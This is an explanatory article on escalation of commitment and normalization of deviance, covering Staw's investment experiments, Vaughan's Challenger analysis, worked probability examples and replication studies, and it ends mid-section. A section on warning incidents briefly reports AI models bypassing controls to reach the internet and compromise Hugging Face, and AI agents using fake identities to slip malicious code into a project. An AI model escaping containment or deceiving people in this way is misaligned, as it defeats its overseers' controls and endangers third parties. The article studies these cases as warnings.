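# Escalation of commitment in technology programs after repeated warning incidents

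## What escalation of commitment and normalization of deviance mean

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Researchers use the two ideas to explain why companies and public agencies sometimes continue with a technology after incidents that suggest the plan is wrong. Escalation of commitment grew out of experiments on business investment, and normalization of deviance out of a sociologist's study of a spacecraft accident. Researchers have only recently applied these ideas to AI companies. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, is the first sustained attempt to apply normalization of deviance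 to the leading AI developers.

### Escalation: the decision to keep investing

The organizational psychologist Barry Staw started this line of research in 1976 with *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*, a laboratory experiment on whether people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. Staw argued that people recommit to justify what they have already done. The experiment has a doubtful record, though the predicament it studied is familiar. FORRT's atlas of repeated studies lists one replication with a mixed result and one that failed.

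In *The escalation of commitment*, Staw (1996) describes an escalation situation as one in which things have gone wrong and trying to correct them can make them worse. For example, a firm that has spent enormous sums on a new product, only to get a cool response from customers, can promote it harder, send it back to the laboratory or scrap it. A bank whose borrower has stopped paying interest can lend more, take extra collateral or get out. Both have already suffered a loss and can either persist or withdraw, but they can't be certain where either choice will lead. Withdrawing is called de-escalation, which means stopping, shrinking or redirecting a program to which an organization had been committed.

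Two things tend to weigh on the decision, and the first is sunk cost, meaning money, time or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. In Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (2018), the management researcher Dustin Sleesman gave California's planned high-speed railway as an example of escalation. Whatever the state had already spent on the railway was a sunk cost. Textbook reasoning leaves such costs out of the decision. If finishing a project costs $40 million and the finished product will earn $30 million, finishing loses $10 million, whether the firm has already spent $5 million or $500 million.

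The other is an optimistic commitment, which is a plan, date, budget or safety claim that holds only if the technology behaves as hoped. NASA, the US space agency, made one when it persuaded Congress to support the space shuttle by projecting a launch rate at which the vehicle would largely pay for itself. Unlike a sunk cost, which lies in the past, an optimistic commitment binds the organization to a future it has described to other people. An incident that casts doubt on the technology also casts doubt on what the organization told them.

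### Normalization: the standard that moves

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years, and Vaughan at first thought this was ordinary misconduct, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. In the National Archives she found that managers had followed NASA's launch rules throughout, but the amount of damage they considered acceptable had grown. The engineers had expected no damage. When a flight came back with some, they analyzed it, reasoned that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and formally accepted the risk. Later reviews compared new damage with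 what earlier reviews had accepted, so the limit rose gradually, with no single decision raising it very far. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, regards the first acceptance as the critical decision. By mid-1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. Some of those who argued against the last launch because of the cold had repeatedly recommended flying with the damage.

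Escalation concerns the decision to keep investing, which a manager may make knowing that the news is bad. Normalization changes the standard people use to judge the evidence before any such decision comes up, so that they no longer see a fault as bad news.

Escalation of commitment and normalization of deviance can each happen without the other. The bank that lends more to a defaulting borrower knows the loan is in trouble, and no safety standard has slipped. In Barkett and colleagues' retelling of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had got used to handling small anomalies with improvised workarounds, which became standard practice. This was normalization, and it required no new investment.

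The distinction matters in practice because putting a new person in charge removes the need to defend an old choice, but the newcomer inherits files in which the fault may already count as acceptable. NASA's later history fits this pattern. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early after the Challenger accident. Insulating foam still kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and striking the vehicle, and reviewers accepted it flight after flight. In 2003 a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia. The case is not a clean test, because budget decisions in the White House and Congress also undid some of the reforms NASA had made between the two accidents.

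### Warnings, and who hears about them

A warning incident is an event that gives evidence of a serious flaw, whether or not it did harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports one from July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a case of misalignment, the usual term for model behavior that departs from what its developers or users intended.

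In a near miss, luck or a last safeguard prevents serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had one the same month, when AI agents invented fake identities to get malicious code into a real software project. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines* that the outcome was harmless only because the human maintainer refused to merge the code. Near misses matter because organizations learn so slowly from full accidents. Tamuz (2004) observes in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that serious accidents are too rare to yield much data and too damaging for an organization to learn by trial and error. But a near miss shows both that something dangerous happened and that the last safeguard held, and people who want to go on can truthfully cite the second part.

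Even a clear warning may not reach anyone with the power to act on it. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. NASA's top administrators knew that the O-rings were eroding, but they relied on the project groups to analyze how serious the erosion was. Each review therefore ratified the project groups' conclusion, and doubts about the erosion did not reach the administrators.

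### How the two combine

For example, a hypothetical company that builds delivery drones has promised its investors and a city council that its drones will fly over houses from June.

The promise makes it harder to learn anything. The company could previously let test results set the date, but now it has time only for the tests that fit before the date. Any engineer who asks for two more months is asking the chief executive to go back to the council. Something similar happened at NASA once it had declared the shuttle "operational". Vaughan found that as long as the numbers showed the boosters were safe to fly, engineers could not interrupt the schedule to test why the hardware was behaving as it was.

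In March, after some 200 test flights, a drone loses track of its position, drifts forty meters and comes down in an empty field. The company takes this near miss seriously and grounds the fleet for a week. The engineers find a loose antenna connector and clamp the connector on every drone.

The clamp fixes only the cause that the engineers found. They still don't know whether the flight software can handle losing its position for any other reason, and finding out would take the two months. The company decides to keep flying. If the March flight was good evidence that the June plan will not work, this decision is the start of escalation.

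Then a hundred flights pass without a drift, and people start to say that the clamp worked. They may be right, but if the clamp did nothing and the fault strikes one flight in 200 on average, independently each time, the chance of a hundred clean flights is still (1 − 1/200)^100, or about 61 percent. The company would need about 600 clean flights in a row before a useless clamp had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a record, and it will not complete that many before June. Barkett and colleagues call this inference false assurance from prior success. Vaughan found it at NASA, where engineers who saw little or no damage on a flight after an anomaly became convinced that they had fixed the problem and understood its cause. She calls such a pattern a mixed signal.

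In May another drone drifts, this time by fifteen meters. Two months earlier that would have grounded the fleet. Now the engineer on duty files it as minor because it is smaller than the forty-meter drift in March. If the day was unusually windy, the drift looks like a freak event that will not recur, which Vaughan calls a weak signal. If small drifts then happen every week, they become routine signals, and people take the pattern as a sign that the machine is working as predicted. The board sees one line in a monthly summary, which reads "position drift, minor, under observation."

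Each process now reinforces the other. The June date gives everyone a reason to accept the May drift, and once they have accepted it, the June date looks sound again. The burden of proof has also shifted since March, when somebody had to show that the drones were safe to fly. In May, anyone who wants to ground them must show that they are dangerous, but the company skipped the tests that would have produced the data.

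### The problem of hindsight

This story could end with or without an accident. The clamp may have fixed the problem completely, and wind may have caused the drift in May. In that case, the drones would fly over houses for years without an inquiry. An investigator would open the company's files only if a drone had hit someone, and would then find the promise, the missing tests, and the drift marked as minor.

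Suppose that a hundred programs each have a warning incident and carry on, and that the flaw proves disastrous in ten of them. Inquiries into all ten find an earlier warning that managers set aside. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that setting a warning aside leads to disaster, although ninety programs did the same and came to no harm. Whether a one-in-ten risk of disaster was worth taking depends on how bad the disaster would be and what would be lost by halting. Programs that do stop are even harder to study, because nobody can observe whether continuing would have led to an accident.

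Continuing is not in itself an error. It counts as escalation only if there is evidence that the plan is failing, and evidence that looks clear afterward may have been unclear at the time. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, argued that much of the early research might not have studied truly failing projects. In Bowen's own experiment, 208 students made investment decisions with feedback of varying clarity. Those who saw the results as ambiguous kept investing, while those who saw them as clearly bad pulled out. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation in which spending continues past the point where it pays without anyone making a mistaken decision.

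The objection is a good one, but ambiguity sometimes comes from the organization itself. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights for plain threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. When a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be tolerating it, NASA would not delay the schedule for a thorough hazard analysis, the one thing that might have made the problem less ambiguous. The drone company does the same when it skips the two months of software tests. An organization in that position can honestly say that the evidence against its plan is inconclusive, even though it is inconclusive partly because of the plan.

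It is fairer to judge a response by whether it followed the evidence available at the time than by its outcome. This is easier if the organization had a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which work must halt. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of normalization exists only after the failure it predicts, but they suggest another test for AI developers. A company's safety policies should change when new safety information comes in if the company is learning, and when competitors move if it is normalizing deviance. This test requires a long series of dated documents, and it cannot establish whether any single decision reflects learning or normalization.

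Hindsight affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Theory can specify the conditions under which continuing is the better bet, but not how often they hold. In laboratory experiments, researchers control what each participant knows and can therefore isolate a cause, but the stakes are small and the participants are often students. Statistical studies of lenders, investors and product developers include decisions that turned out well as well as those that turned out badly, so they are the best guard against drawing conclusions from failures alone. However, they seldom show what the people involved believed. Evidence of those beliefs comes from letters, minutes and sworn testimony, such as those used in inquiries into medical products and self-driving cars, but these inquiries usually begin because something has gone wrong.

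AI developers have left a newer kind of record in incident reports and safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which model capabilities or behaviors require which safeguards. Readers can compare a framework's text before and after an incident. But outsiders can study only disclosed incidents, so Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that their explanations of the 2026 incidents are plausible. Trials of remedies can supply some of the missing evidence. If handing the decision to someone with no stake in the original plan changes what an organization does, that is evidence about why it was continuing.

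## Why organizations continue after warnings, and when they are right to

Working out what a company would do if it followed the evidence helps to tell reasonable decisions to continue from unreasonable ones. Suppose that engineers put the chance of a serious flaw in a new technology at 10 percent, and that a warning incident is three times as likely if the flaw exists as if it does not. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each warning multiplies the first number by three. The odds become 3 to 9 after one warning, 9 to 9 after two and 27 to 9 after three, so the chance of a flaw rises to 25, 50 and then 75 percent.

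The decision also depends on the stakes. Let B be the gain from continuing if the technology is sound, and L the loss if it is flawed, both compared with stopping now. If p is the probability of the flaw, continuing is better on average when (1 − p)B > pL, or p < B/(B + L). When the loss is twice the gain, this limit is one third, so the company should continue after the first warning and stop after the second.

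| Independent warnings | Probability of a serious flaw | Average result of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.70 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.25 |

Companies have to guess at these numbers, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10 percent, and the program only breaks even before any warning. A company that leaves harm to other people out of the loss, L, will set its limit too high. The warnings must also be independent, since three alarms from one faulty sensor are closer to one warning than to three.

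### Why people go past the limit

Staw's explanation, self-justification, concerns how people interpret warnings. As Radzicki and colleagues summarize it, a manager who gets poor results from a chosen project looks for ways to repair the earlier choice and pays less attention to the alternatives. In the example, such a manager would treat an incident that should triple the odds as if it hardly changed them. If self-justification is the cause, two managers with the same file should decide differently when only one started the project. Banks provide a natural test, because loans sometimes pass to a new officer. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), an early study, found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement makes people persist more. It did find that people who had already spent money on a project rated its chances higher than people who had not.

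Prospect theory can explain why even a manager who didn't choose a failing project might continue it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Glen Whyte later applied this to escalation. Suppose a firm has spent $10 million on a product that is doing badly. It can stop and accept the loss, or spend another $5 million for a one-in-four chance of getting all $15 million back. Stopping loses $10 million and continuing loses $11.25 million on average, so the firm should stop. But if the pain of a loss grows with, say, its square root, stopping hurts by √10, or 3.16, and continuing hurts by 0.75 × √15, or 2.90, on average, so the manager gambles to avoid the certain loss.

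For a manager who counts from today, stopping costs nothing, and continuing offers a one-in-four chance of gaining $10 million against a three-in-four chance of losing $5 million. Under the same square-root rule for gains and losses, this manager stops. Prospect theory therefore implies that a newcomer who inherits the old accounts will gamble much as the founder would, and that restarting the accounts will make stopping more likely even if the founder stays in charge. *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* (Morgan and Hansen, 2006) compared the two theories after removing differences in framing between its experimental conditions, and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better in that setting.

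A manager can also continue a project while knowing it is a bad one. In a 1989 economic model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, the manager learns privately that another course would be better, but switching would show the owners that the first choice was poor and lower their opinion of the manager's ability. Continuing hides this, so it may be the best decision for the manager's career even though it is bad for the owners, who pay for the project. If this explanation is right, escalation should decrease once the owners can see the same data as the manager, whereas sharing the data would do little about self-justification or the fear of a certain loss. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which unequal information played a key role in when people escalated.

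People seem to reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked participants to judge a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Participants credited an executive who finished the product anyway with more integrity than one who cut the losses, though the difference in perceived ability was small and statistically uncertain. In a second experiment, participants entrusted 29 percent more money to people who had chosen to finish. Yet when participants made the choice themselves, they persisted about as often in private as in public. This counts against the idea that people persist to impress an audience, although Dorison and colleagues suggest that they may have absorbed the audience's view long before. It is less relevant to the 1989 model, which depends on bad news that only the manager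 has, because the observers in these experiments also knew about the competitor.

Vaughan's explanation applies to organizations where people are neither defending themselves nor hiding anything. Structural secrecy keeps evidence from the people who decide, and production pressure (to meet a schedule or budget) limits the evidence that anyone collects. A flaw may be 50 percent likely given everything the organization knows, but 10 percent likely given what the decision-maker has read. Vaughan found that NASA staff explained away unwelcome test results, but she writes, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because they believed that flying was safe. The presidential commission on the accident had mistaken NASA's waivers, which were a formal procedure, for a reckless waiving of requirements.

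Documents written before an accident can help distinguish Vaughan's account from the reputation account. If managers were protecting their careers, their private notes should show that they knew about the trouble, whereas if Vaughan is right, the notes should show that they believed the risk was acceptable. In that case, new managers or better bonuses would change little, but showing decision-makers the raw evidence might help a good deal. Relieving economic and schedule pressure may be harder, because much of it comes from outside the organization. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan warned that these pressures persisted at NASA after both shuttle accidents, and that safety depended on changing outsiders' expectations as well as the agency's culture.

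Finally, a company may understand the evidence and still continue because its rival will not stop. Suppose that a company halting alone would lose customers worth 1 to the rival. Continuing is then the better choice if its expected result is above −1, which is true with B = 1 and L = 2 until p reaches two thirds. The company therefore continues after the second warning and stops only after the third. If two such companies with the same technology each put the probability of the flaw at 50 percent, both would do better by halting together, for a result of 0, than by both continuing, for an average of −0.5. But neither will halt first, because a company that halts alone gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 it expects from continuing.

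If competition causes escalation, a rule that binds both competitors should make a difference, but changing managers, restarting the accounts or sharing all the data should not. Barkett and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether an AI developer's safety policies change when its competitors act. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of sunk cost bias are mostly organizational and probably have causes like competition, with little contribution from psychology. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on framing, but those experiments don't show how much framing matters in a company with a rival. Several causes can also operate at once, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found support for a mixture.

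### The case for continuing

The example so far has assumed clear warnings. Suppose instead that each incident is only 1.2 times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. It would then take nine incidents to raise the probability of the flaw from 10 percent to above one third. A company that continued after each of the first eight would have been right to do so, even though it would look stubborn in an inquiry.

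Bowen's further objection to the early research, in Radzicki and colleagues' account, is that news can show a project is failing only if the decision-maker already had a credible standard to compare it with. Their example is Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, which Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had treated as a model case of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and the estimated operating loss passed $300 million. But William Bennett, the provincial premier behind it, told Radzicki and colleagues in an interview that the fair was supposed to attract international attention, tourism and trade, and to leave useful infrastructure behind. By that standard, an operating loss did not show that the fair had failed.

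But Bennett had staked his career on the fair, and it is hard to say what result would have counted as failing to attract attention. When no standard for failure was set, it is unfair to accuse a decision-maker of a clear error, but that doesn't make the decision a good one, particularly if the decision-maker could have set a standard.

Ambiguous feedback can also affect decisions after the feedback becomes clear. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave participants several chances to spend money on marketing a software product. Some received clear feedback at first and others ambiguous feedback, and then all received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. This could be reasonable, because someone who has learned that the reports are unreliable should put less weight on the next one. It is still worrying for a safety program, because a long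 run of unclear incidents may leave people slow to react to a clear one.

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have good reason to consider past spending, because their reputation matters, because their time and money are limited, and because past spending carries information about the chance that the next round of effort will succeed. In an earlier version, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, they point out that past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only in the special case where this chance stays exactly constant.

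Failed attempts can be a reason to continue or to stop. Suppose a team knows that a fault has one of ten equally likely causes and checks them in turn. The first check has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the cause, but after seven failures the next has a 1 in 3 chance, which is a good reason to continue. Suppose another team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a fault can be repaired at all, and that each attempt would succeed 20 percent of the time if it can. The first attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, but after five failures the next has only about a 5 percent chance, so the team should consider stopping. McAfee and colleagues are right that ignoring sunk costs can mean throwing away evidence, but a manager who cites their argument to justify continuing still has to explain why the project resembles the first case.

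A team with one year left may sensibly stay with an old technology that it would not choose if it were starting now, because it has little time to make up for the effort of learning a new one.

An organization may also be right to continue because doing so keeps a real option open. A real option is an investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more once it has learned more. Suppose that keeping a project alive for another quarter costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of producing results that make the project worth $80 million. The money will be wasted four times out of five, but the quarter is still worth funding because the average return is $16 million, a profit of $6 million. McAfee and colleagues add that a large loss can even make the option more valuable if it shows that results vary widely, since a large gain is then possible too. An outsider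 who watched the project use up money every quarter could easily mistake the decision to keep the option open for escalation.

### An option needs an exit

The $6 million average profit depends on the company stopping if the results are bad. Bad results occur four times out of five, so spending $10 million on one more useless quarter each time would lower the average by $8 million, turning the profit into a $2 million loss.

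Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often value a project as if they could abandon it, and then find that they can't. The holder of a financial option sees its price in the market, cannot influence the underlying asset and has to decide by an expiry date. A technology project usually has no such date, and the people working on it also produce much of the evidence about how it is going. Nor can anyone prove that it has failed, because a team that misses a milestone might still succeed with more time, more money, a different design or other customers.

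Adner and Levinthal also distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with twenty projects can drop one without much trouble, but the managers running it know less about other uses for the money, and their careers may suffer if it ends. At one high-technology firm, people spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognized as needing to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

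A reviewer who correctly ignores sunk costs may still approve a project that should never have been started, and may approve it again after the next overrun. Suppose a project will cost $40 million in total and earn $30 million. It isn't worth starting, but suppose the company believed a lower estimate and has already spent $15 million. Finishing will now cost another $25 million and bring in $30 million, so the company should finish. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, uses the phrase "rational escalation" for continuing in the presence of sunk costs.

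Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to restrict the project at the outset with milestones, strict deadlines and a fixed target market. But a project that fails at its original task sometimes turns up something better, and a strict deadline may end the project before it does. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal argued that efficient abandonment involves a strategic tradeoff, in reply to scholars who had treated it as a matter of implementation. A company might reasonably accept some wasted money on a commercial project for the sake of discoveries. The balance is different when the technology may be dangerous, because continuing to operate it may harm other people, and the company can often keep experimenting without putting them at risk.

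The option argument supports testing more strongly than it supports carrying on. After the first warning in the opening example, when p is 25 percent, continuing is worth 0.25 on average. If a test could show conclusively whether the flaw exists, the company would go ahead only in the 75 percent of cases where the technology is sound, and its average result would rise to 0.75. It should be willing to pay up to 0.5 for the test, half of what it would gain if the technology is sound, but the test is worth nothing if the company would go ahead whatever the result.

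### What a repair is worth

The table at the start assumes that nothing changes between warnings. In practice, a company usually repairs something after each incident, and a repair can be a good reason to lower the estimate. But if the company lowers the estimate after every repair, the evidence from successive warnings may never accumulate.

A team can continue indefinitely if it declares each incident fixed and returns to its original estimate of a 10 percent chance that there is an underlying flaw. The next incident raises the estimate to 25 percent, which is below the limit of one third, so the team makes another repair and resets the estimate to 10 percent. If none of the repairs touched the flaw, ten independent warnings would justify odds of 6,561 to 1 that it is there, but the team's estimate never rises above 25 percent. Each decision looks careful because the team investigated the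 incident, fixed something and checked that the risk was within the limit. Columbia Magazine describes a similar pattern at NASA, where engineers added heat-resistant putty to the O-ring joints as an extra sealant, and each safe return of the shuttle made the latest fix seem to have worked.

The estimate should fall further the more likely the repair is to have removed the flaw. If that chance is f, an estimate of p falls to p(1 − f). To bring the estimate back to 10 percent, the team needs f to be 60 percent if the estimate was 25 percent, 80 percent if it was 50 percent, and 87 percent if it was 75 percent. So after more warnings, the team must be more confident in its repair, even though its record gives it less reason to be.

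If the first repair had a 60 percent chance of removing the flaw, the team was right to lower its estimate back to 10 percent. A second warning raises it to 25 percent again. But if the flaw survived the first repair, a second repair of the same kind is unlikely to remove it, so the estimate should stay near 25 percent. A third warning then raises it to 50 percent, past the limit. A good repair therefore justifies continuing through one extra warning. To justify another reset, the team would need a different kind of repair and separate evidence that it works.

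That evidence is strongest when engineers can reproduce the failure, explain how it happened and show that it no longer happens under the same conditions after the repair. They also need to look for other ways the same failure could happen, which the drone company did not do after clamping its antenna connectors. Similarly, an AI developer that retrains a model after a warning incident has good reason to lower its estimate if the behavior also disappears in situations that the retraining did not cover. The developer should hardly change its estimate if the behavior disappears only in the test that first revealed it.

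## Laboratory experiments on persistence and near misses

In a company, the manager who started a failing project usually also knows it best, has the most to lose and hears the bad news first. In a laboratory, researchers can separate responsibility for the project from these other factors by giving all participants the same bad news and varying only who made the first decision. Staw did this in 1976, and most later experiments on escalation use some version of his task.

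### Staw's investment task

For course credit, about 240 business students played a financial executive at a fictitious company with falling earnings. The company's directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into research and development at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Roughly half of the students read ten years of sales and earnings figures, chose a division and wrote a short justification. The others read that someone else had already chosen the division.

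The scenario then moved forward five years. Some students learned that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and the rest learned the reverse. Everyone had another $20 million to split between the two divisions in any proportion.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports results for 119 students who had made the first choice themselves. Those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13.0 million), compared with 46.0 percent ($9.2 million) among those whose division had done well. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. Self-justification can explain this, since only the students who made the first choice had a decision of their own to defend.

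Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that the students could rationally have favored either division, because they could not work out which would earn more from the next dollar. A division that has lost money for five years might be hopeless, or it might be the one that most needs new products. The experiment can therefore show that responsibility changes a decision, but not that it makes the decision worse.

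### What happened when others repeated it

Armstrong and colleagues obtained the case materials from Staw and changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Some saw five years of results, and others saw the same figures labeled as five quarters.

| Decision and participants | Number | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
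|---|---|---|---|
| Research, undergraduates (Staw) | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students, yearly figures | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates, yearly | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates, quarterly | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates, yearly | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates, quarterly | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
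| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates, yearly | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates, quarterly | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Across the seven new comparisons, participants reinvested an average of 54.1 percent after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. Only two comparisons, both with quarterly figures, showed more reinvestment after bad results, as Staw had found, and neither difference was statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues had suspected that people stay with a choice when they think it has not had time to work, which would be reasonable. But in the quarterly product-design comparison, participants reinvested less after bad results.

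Everyone in these experiments was responsible for the first choice, so the results can't show whether responsibility matters. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) has the same limitation, because it repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation. It found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 participants reinvested 46 percent on average.

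Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated Staw's experiment more completely in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They translated his text into Polish, ran all four conditions online and analyzed 365 responses. Participants put more money into the division that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. Responsibility made no detectable difference, either overall or after bad results.

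This result counts seriously against the original finding but doesn't refute it. Białek and colleagues left out the written justification, which may have been part of what made Staw's students feel responsible. Their sample also had less power to detect Staw's effect than it appears to. It gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two halves of the sample. But Staw's effect was concentrated in one of four groups, and by the usual calculation it would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for them to have the same chance of detecting that pattern.

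Other results are more favorable. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation among 257 undergraduates, but that neither was necessary for it. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version under the standard rules of experimental economics. They found that participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and the participants had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues also mention a study in which German but not Chinese participants escalated.

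Responsibility probably makes some people persist in some settings, but Staw's difference of almost 19 percentage points is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The idea that responsible people avoid bad news also has less support than one might expect. An influential 1987 study reported that they searched for information in a biased way. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) repeated it with a much larger sample and ran two improved versions. In none of the three experiments did people responsible for a failure search differently from people who were not. If this holds in companies, giving a project's founder more reports will not help much, because founders already read the reports they get.

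### Sunk costs are a separate question

Staw varied who had made the first investment, but everyone faced the same $10 million of past spending, so the experiment could not show whether the spending itself matters. In their meta-analysis, *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) statistically pooled 98 results from experiments and other studies that varied the amount. They found clear evidence that people favor the option on which they have already spent more.

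Roth and colleagues distinguish two types of decision. In a utilization decision, someone decides whether to use something they have already paid for. Arkes and Blumer, for example, asked people to imagine that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, and many chose the more expensive trip although they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. In a progress decision, someone decides whether to spend the additional money needed to finish a project. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model it has already paid for faces something like a utilization decision, while a developer deciding whether to fund another round of training faces a progress decision.

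The effect appeared in both utilization and progress decisions, but its size and the factors that changed it differed. In utilization decisions it weakened as time passed after the payment, perhaps because people gradually write off what they have spent. Roth and colleagues expected it to strengthen over time in progress decisions, since each new round of funding adds to what a manager has to justify. Staw and a colleague had found an irregular pattern in 1977, when participants in a business case invested significantly more in the third decision than in the second.

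Progress decisions are harder to interpret because a project that has used 90 percent of its budget is usually also close to completion. Finishing it may be sensible even for a manager who ignores sunk costs, because little remains to be paid. An experiment that varies the money spent without holding the remaining cost constant will record this as a sunk-cost effect. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pooled effects may include other influences, especially in progress decisions.

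The meta-analysis also excludes the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, because their results could not be converted into the measure it required. Its search did not include the phrase "escalation of commitment". It is therefore good evidence that past spending matters, but it should not count as support for Staw's finding about responsibility.

The main synthesis of that broader literature is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the determinants of escalation after more than 35 years of research. Sleesman and colleagues treat sunk cost as only one driver among several, and they consider escalation one of the most robust and costly decision errors. "Robust" seems too strong for the effect of responsibility, which failed to replicate in 2021. The word is easier to defend for the wider claim that people often persist when they should not,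 which can be true for several reasons at once.

### From a short task to a long program

Armstrong and colleagues told their first participants that the task would take about 15 minutes. A technology program lasts years, so the effects measured in the laboratory could be larger or smaller than those in real programs.

A small bias can have a large effect if it recurs. Suppose a sensible manager has a 50 percent chance of stopping a failing project at each quarterly review, and a biased manager has a 40 percent chance. After four reviews, the chance that the project is still running is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, under the first manager and 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, under the second. An experiment with one decision would show a difference of only ten percentage points, but over a year the bias roughly doubles the number of failing projects that survive.

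This assumes that the bias stays the same, but it may not. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which escalation occurred at first but did not persist after repeated bad news. The increase in the third decision of the 1977 study suggests the opposite, so the experiments don't show whether long programs correct the error or compound it.

Another difficulty is that most of these experiments use imaginary money. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse when making actual choices in an experimental task. In a computer treasure hunt that Roth and colleagues describe, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when they decided whether to keep digging there. But real effort does not always remove the effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost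 Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for one better in every respect. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery, and general attachment to things one owns accounted for only about a third of this.

Experiments on students may overstate the sunk-cost effect for senior executives, because Roth and colleagues found that sunk costs had an especially strong influence on students and young people. However, economic training did not reliably protect people from the effect. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers instead. Unlike students who see a single case, these managers had a history of earlier decisions, and those who had once persisted with a failing project reacted differently in their next product decision from those who had once abandoned a promising one.

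The biggest omission in these experiments is the organizational setting. Staw's participants read the profit figures themselves, with no project group summarizing them first, so structural secrecy could not operate. They also faced no rival about to launch a competing product, and they could not order a test. In the fourth experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, 61 percent of participants wanted more information but had to divide the money without it. In a company, the founder of a project might show bias mainly by deciding that no further test is necessary, and Staw's measure would not detect this.

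The experiments can support the claim that making a person responsible, or increasing what the person has spent, can sometimes change the decision when everything else is the same. They help little in predicting how often a company will continue for too long, or by how much.

### Why near misses can be reassuring

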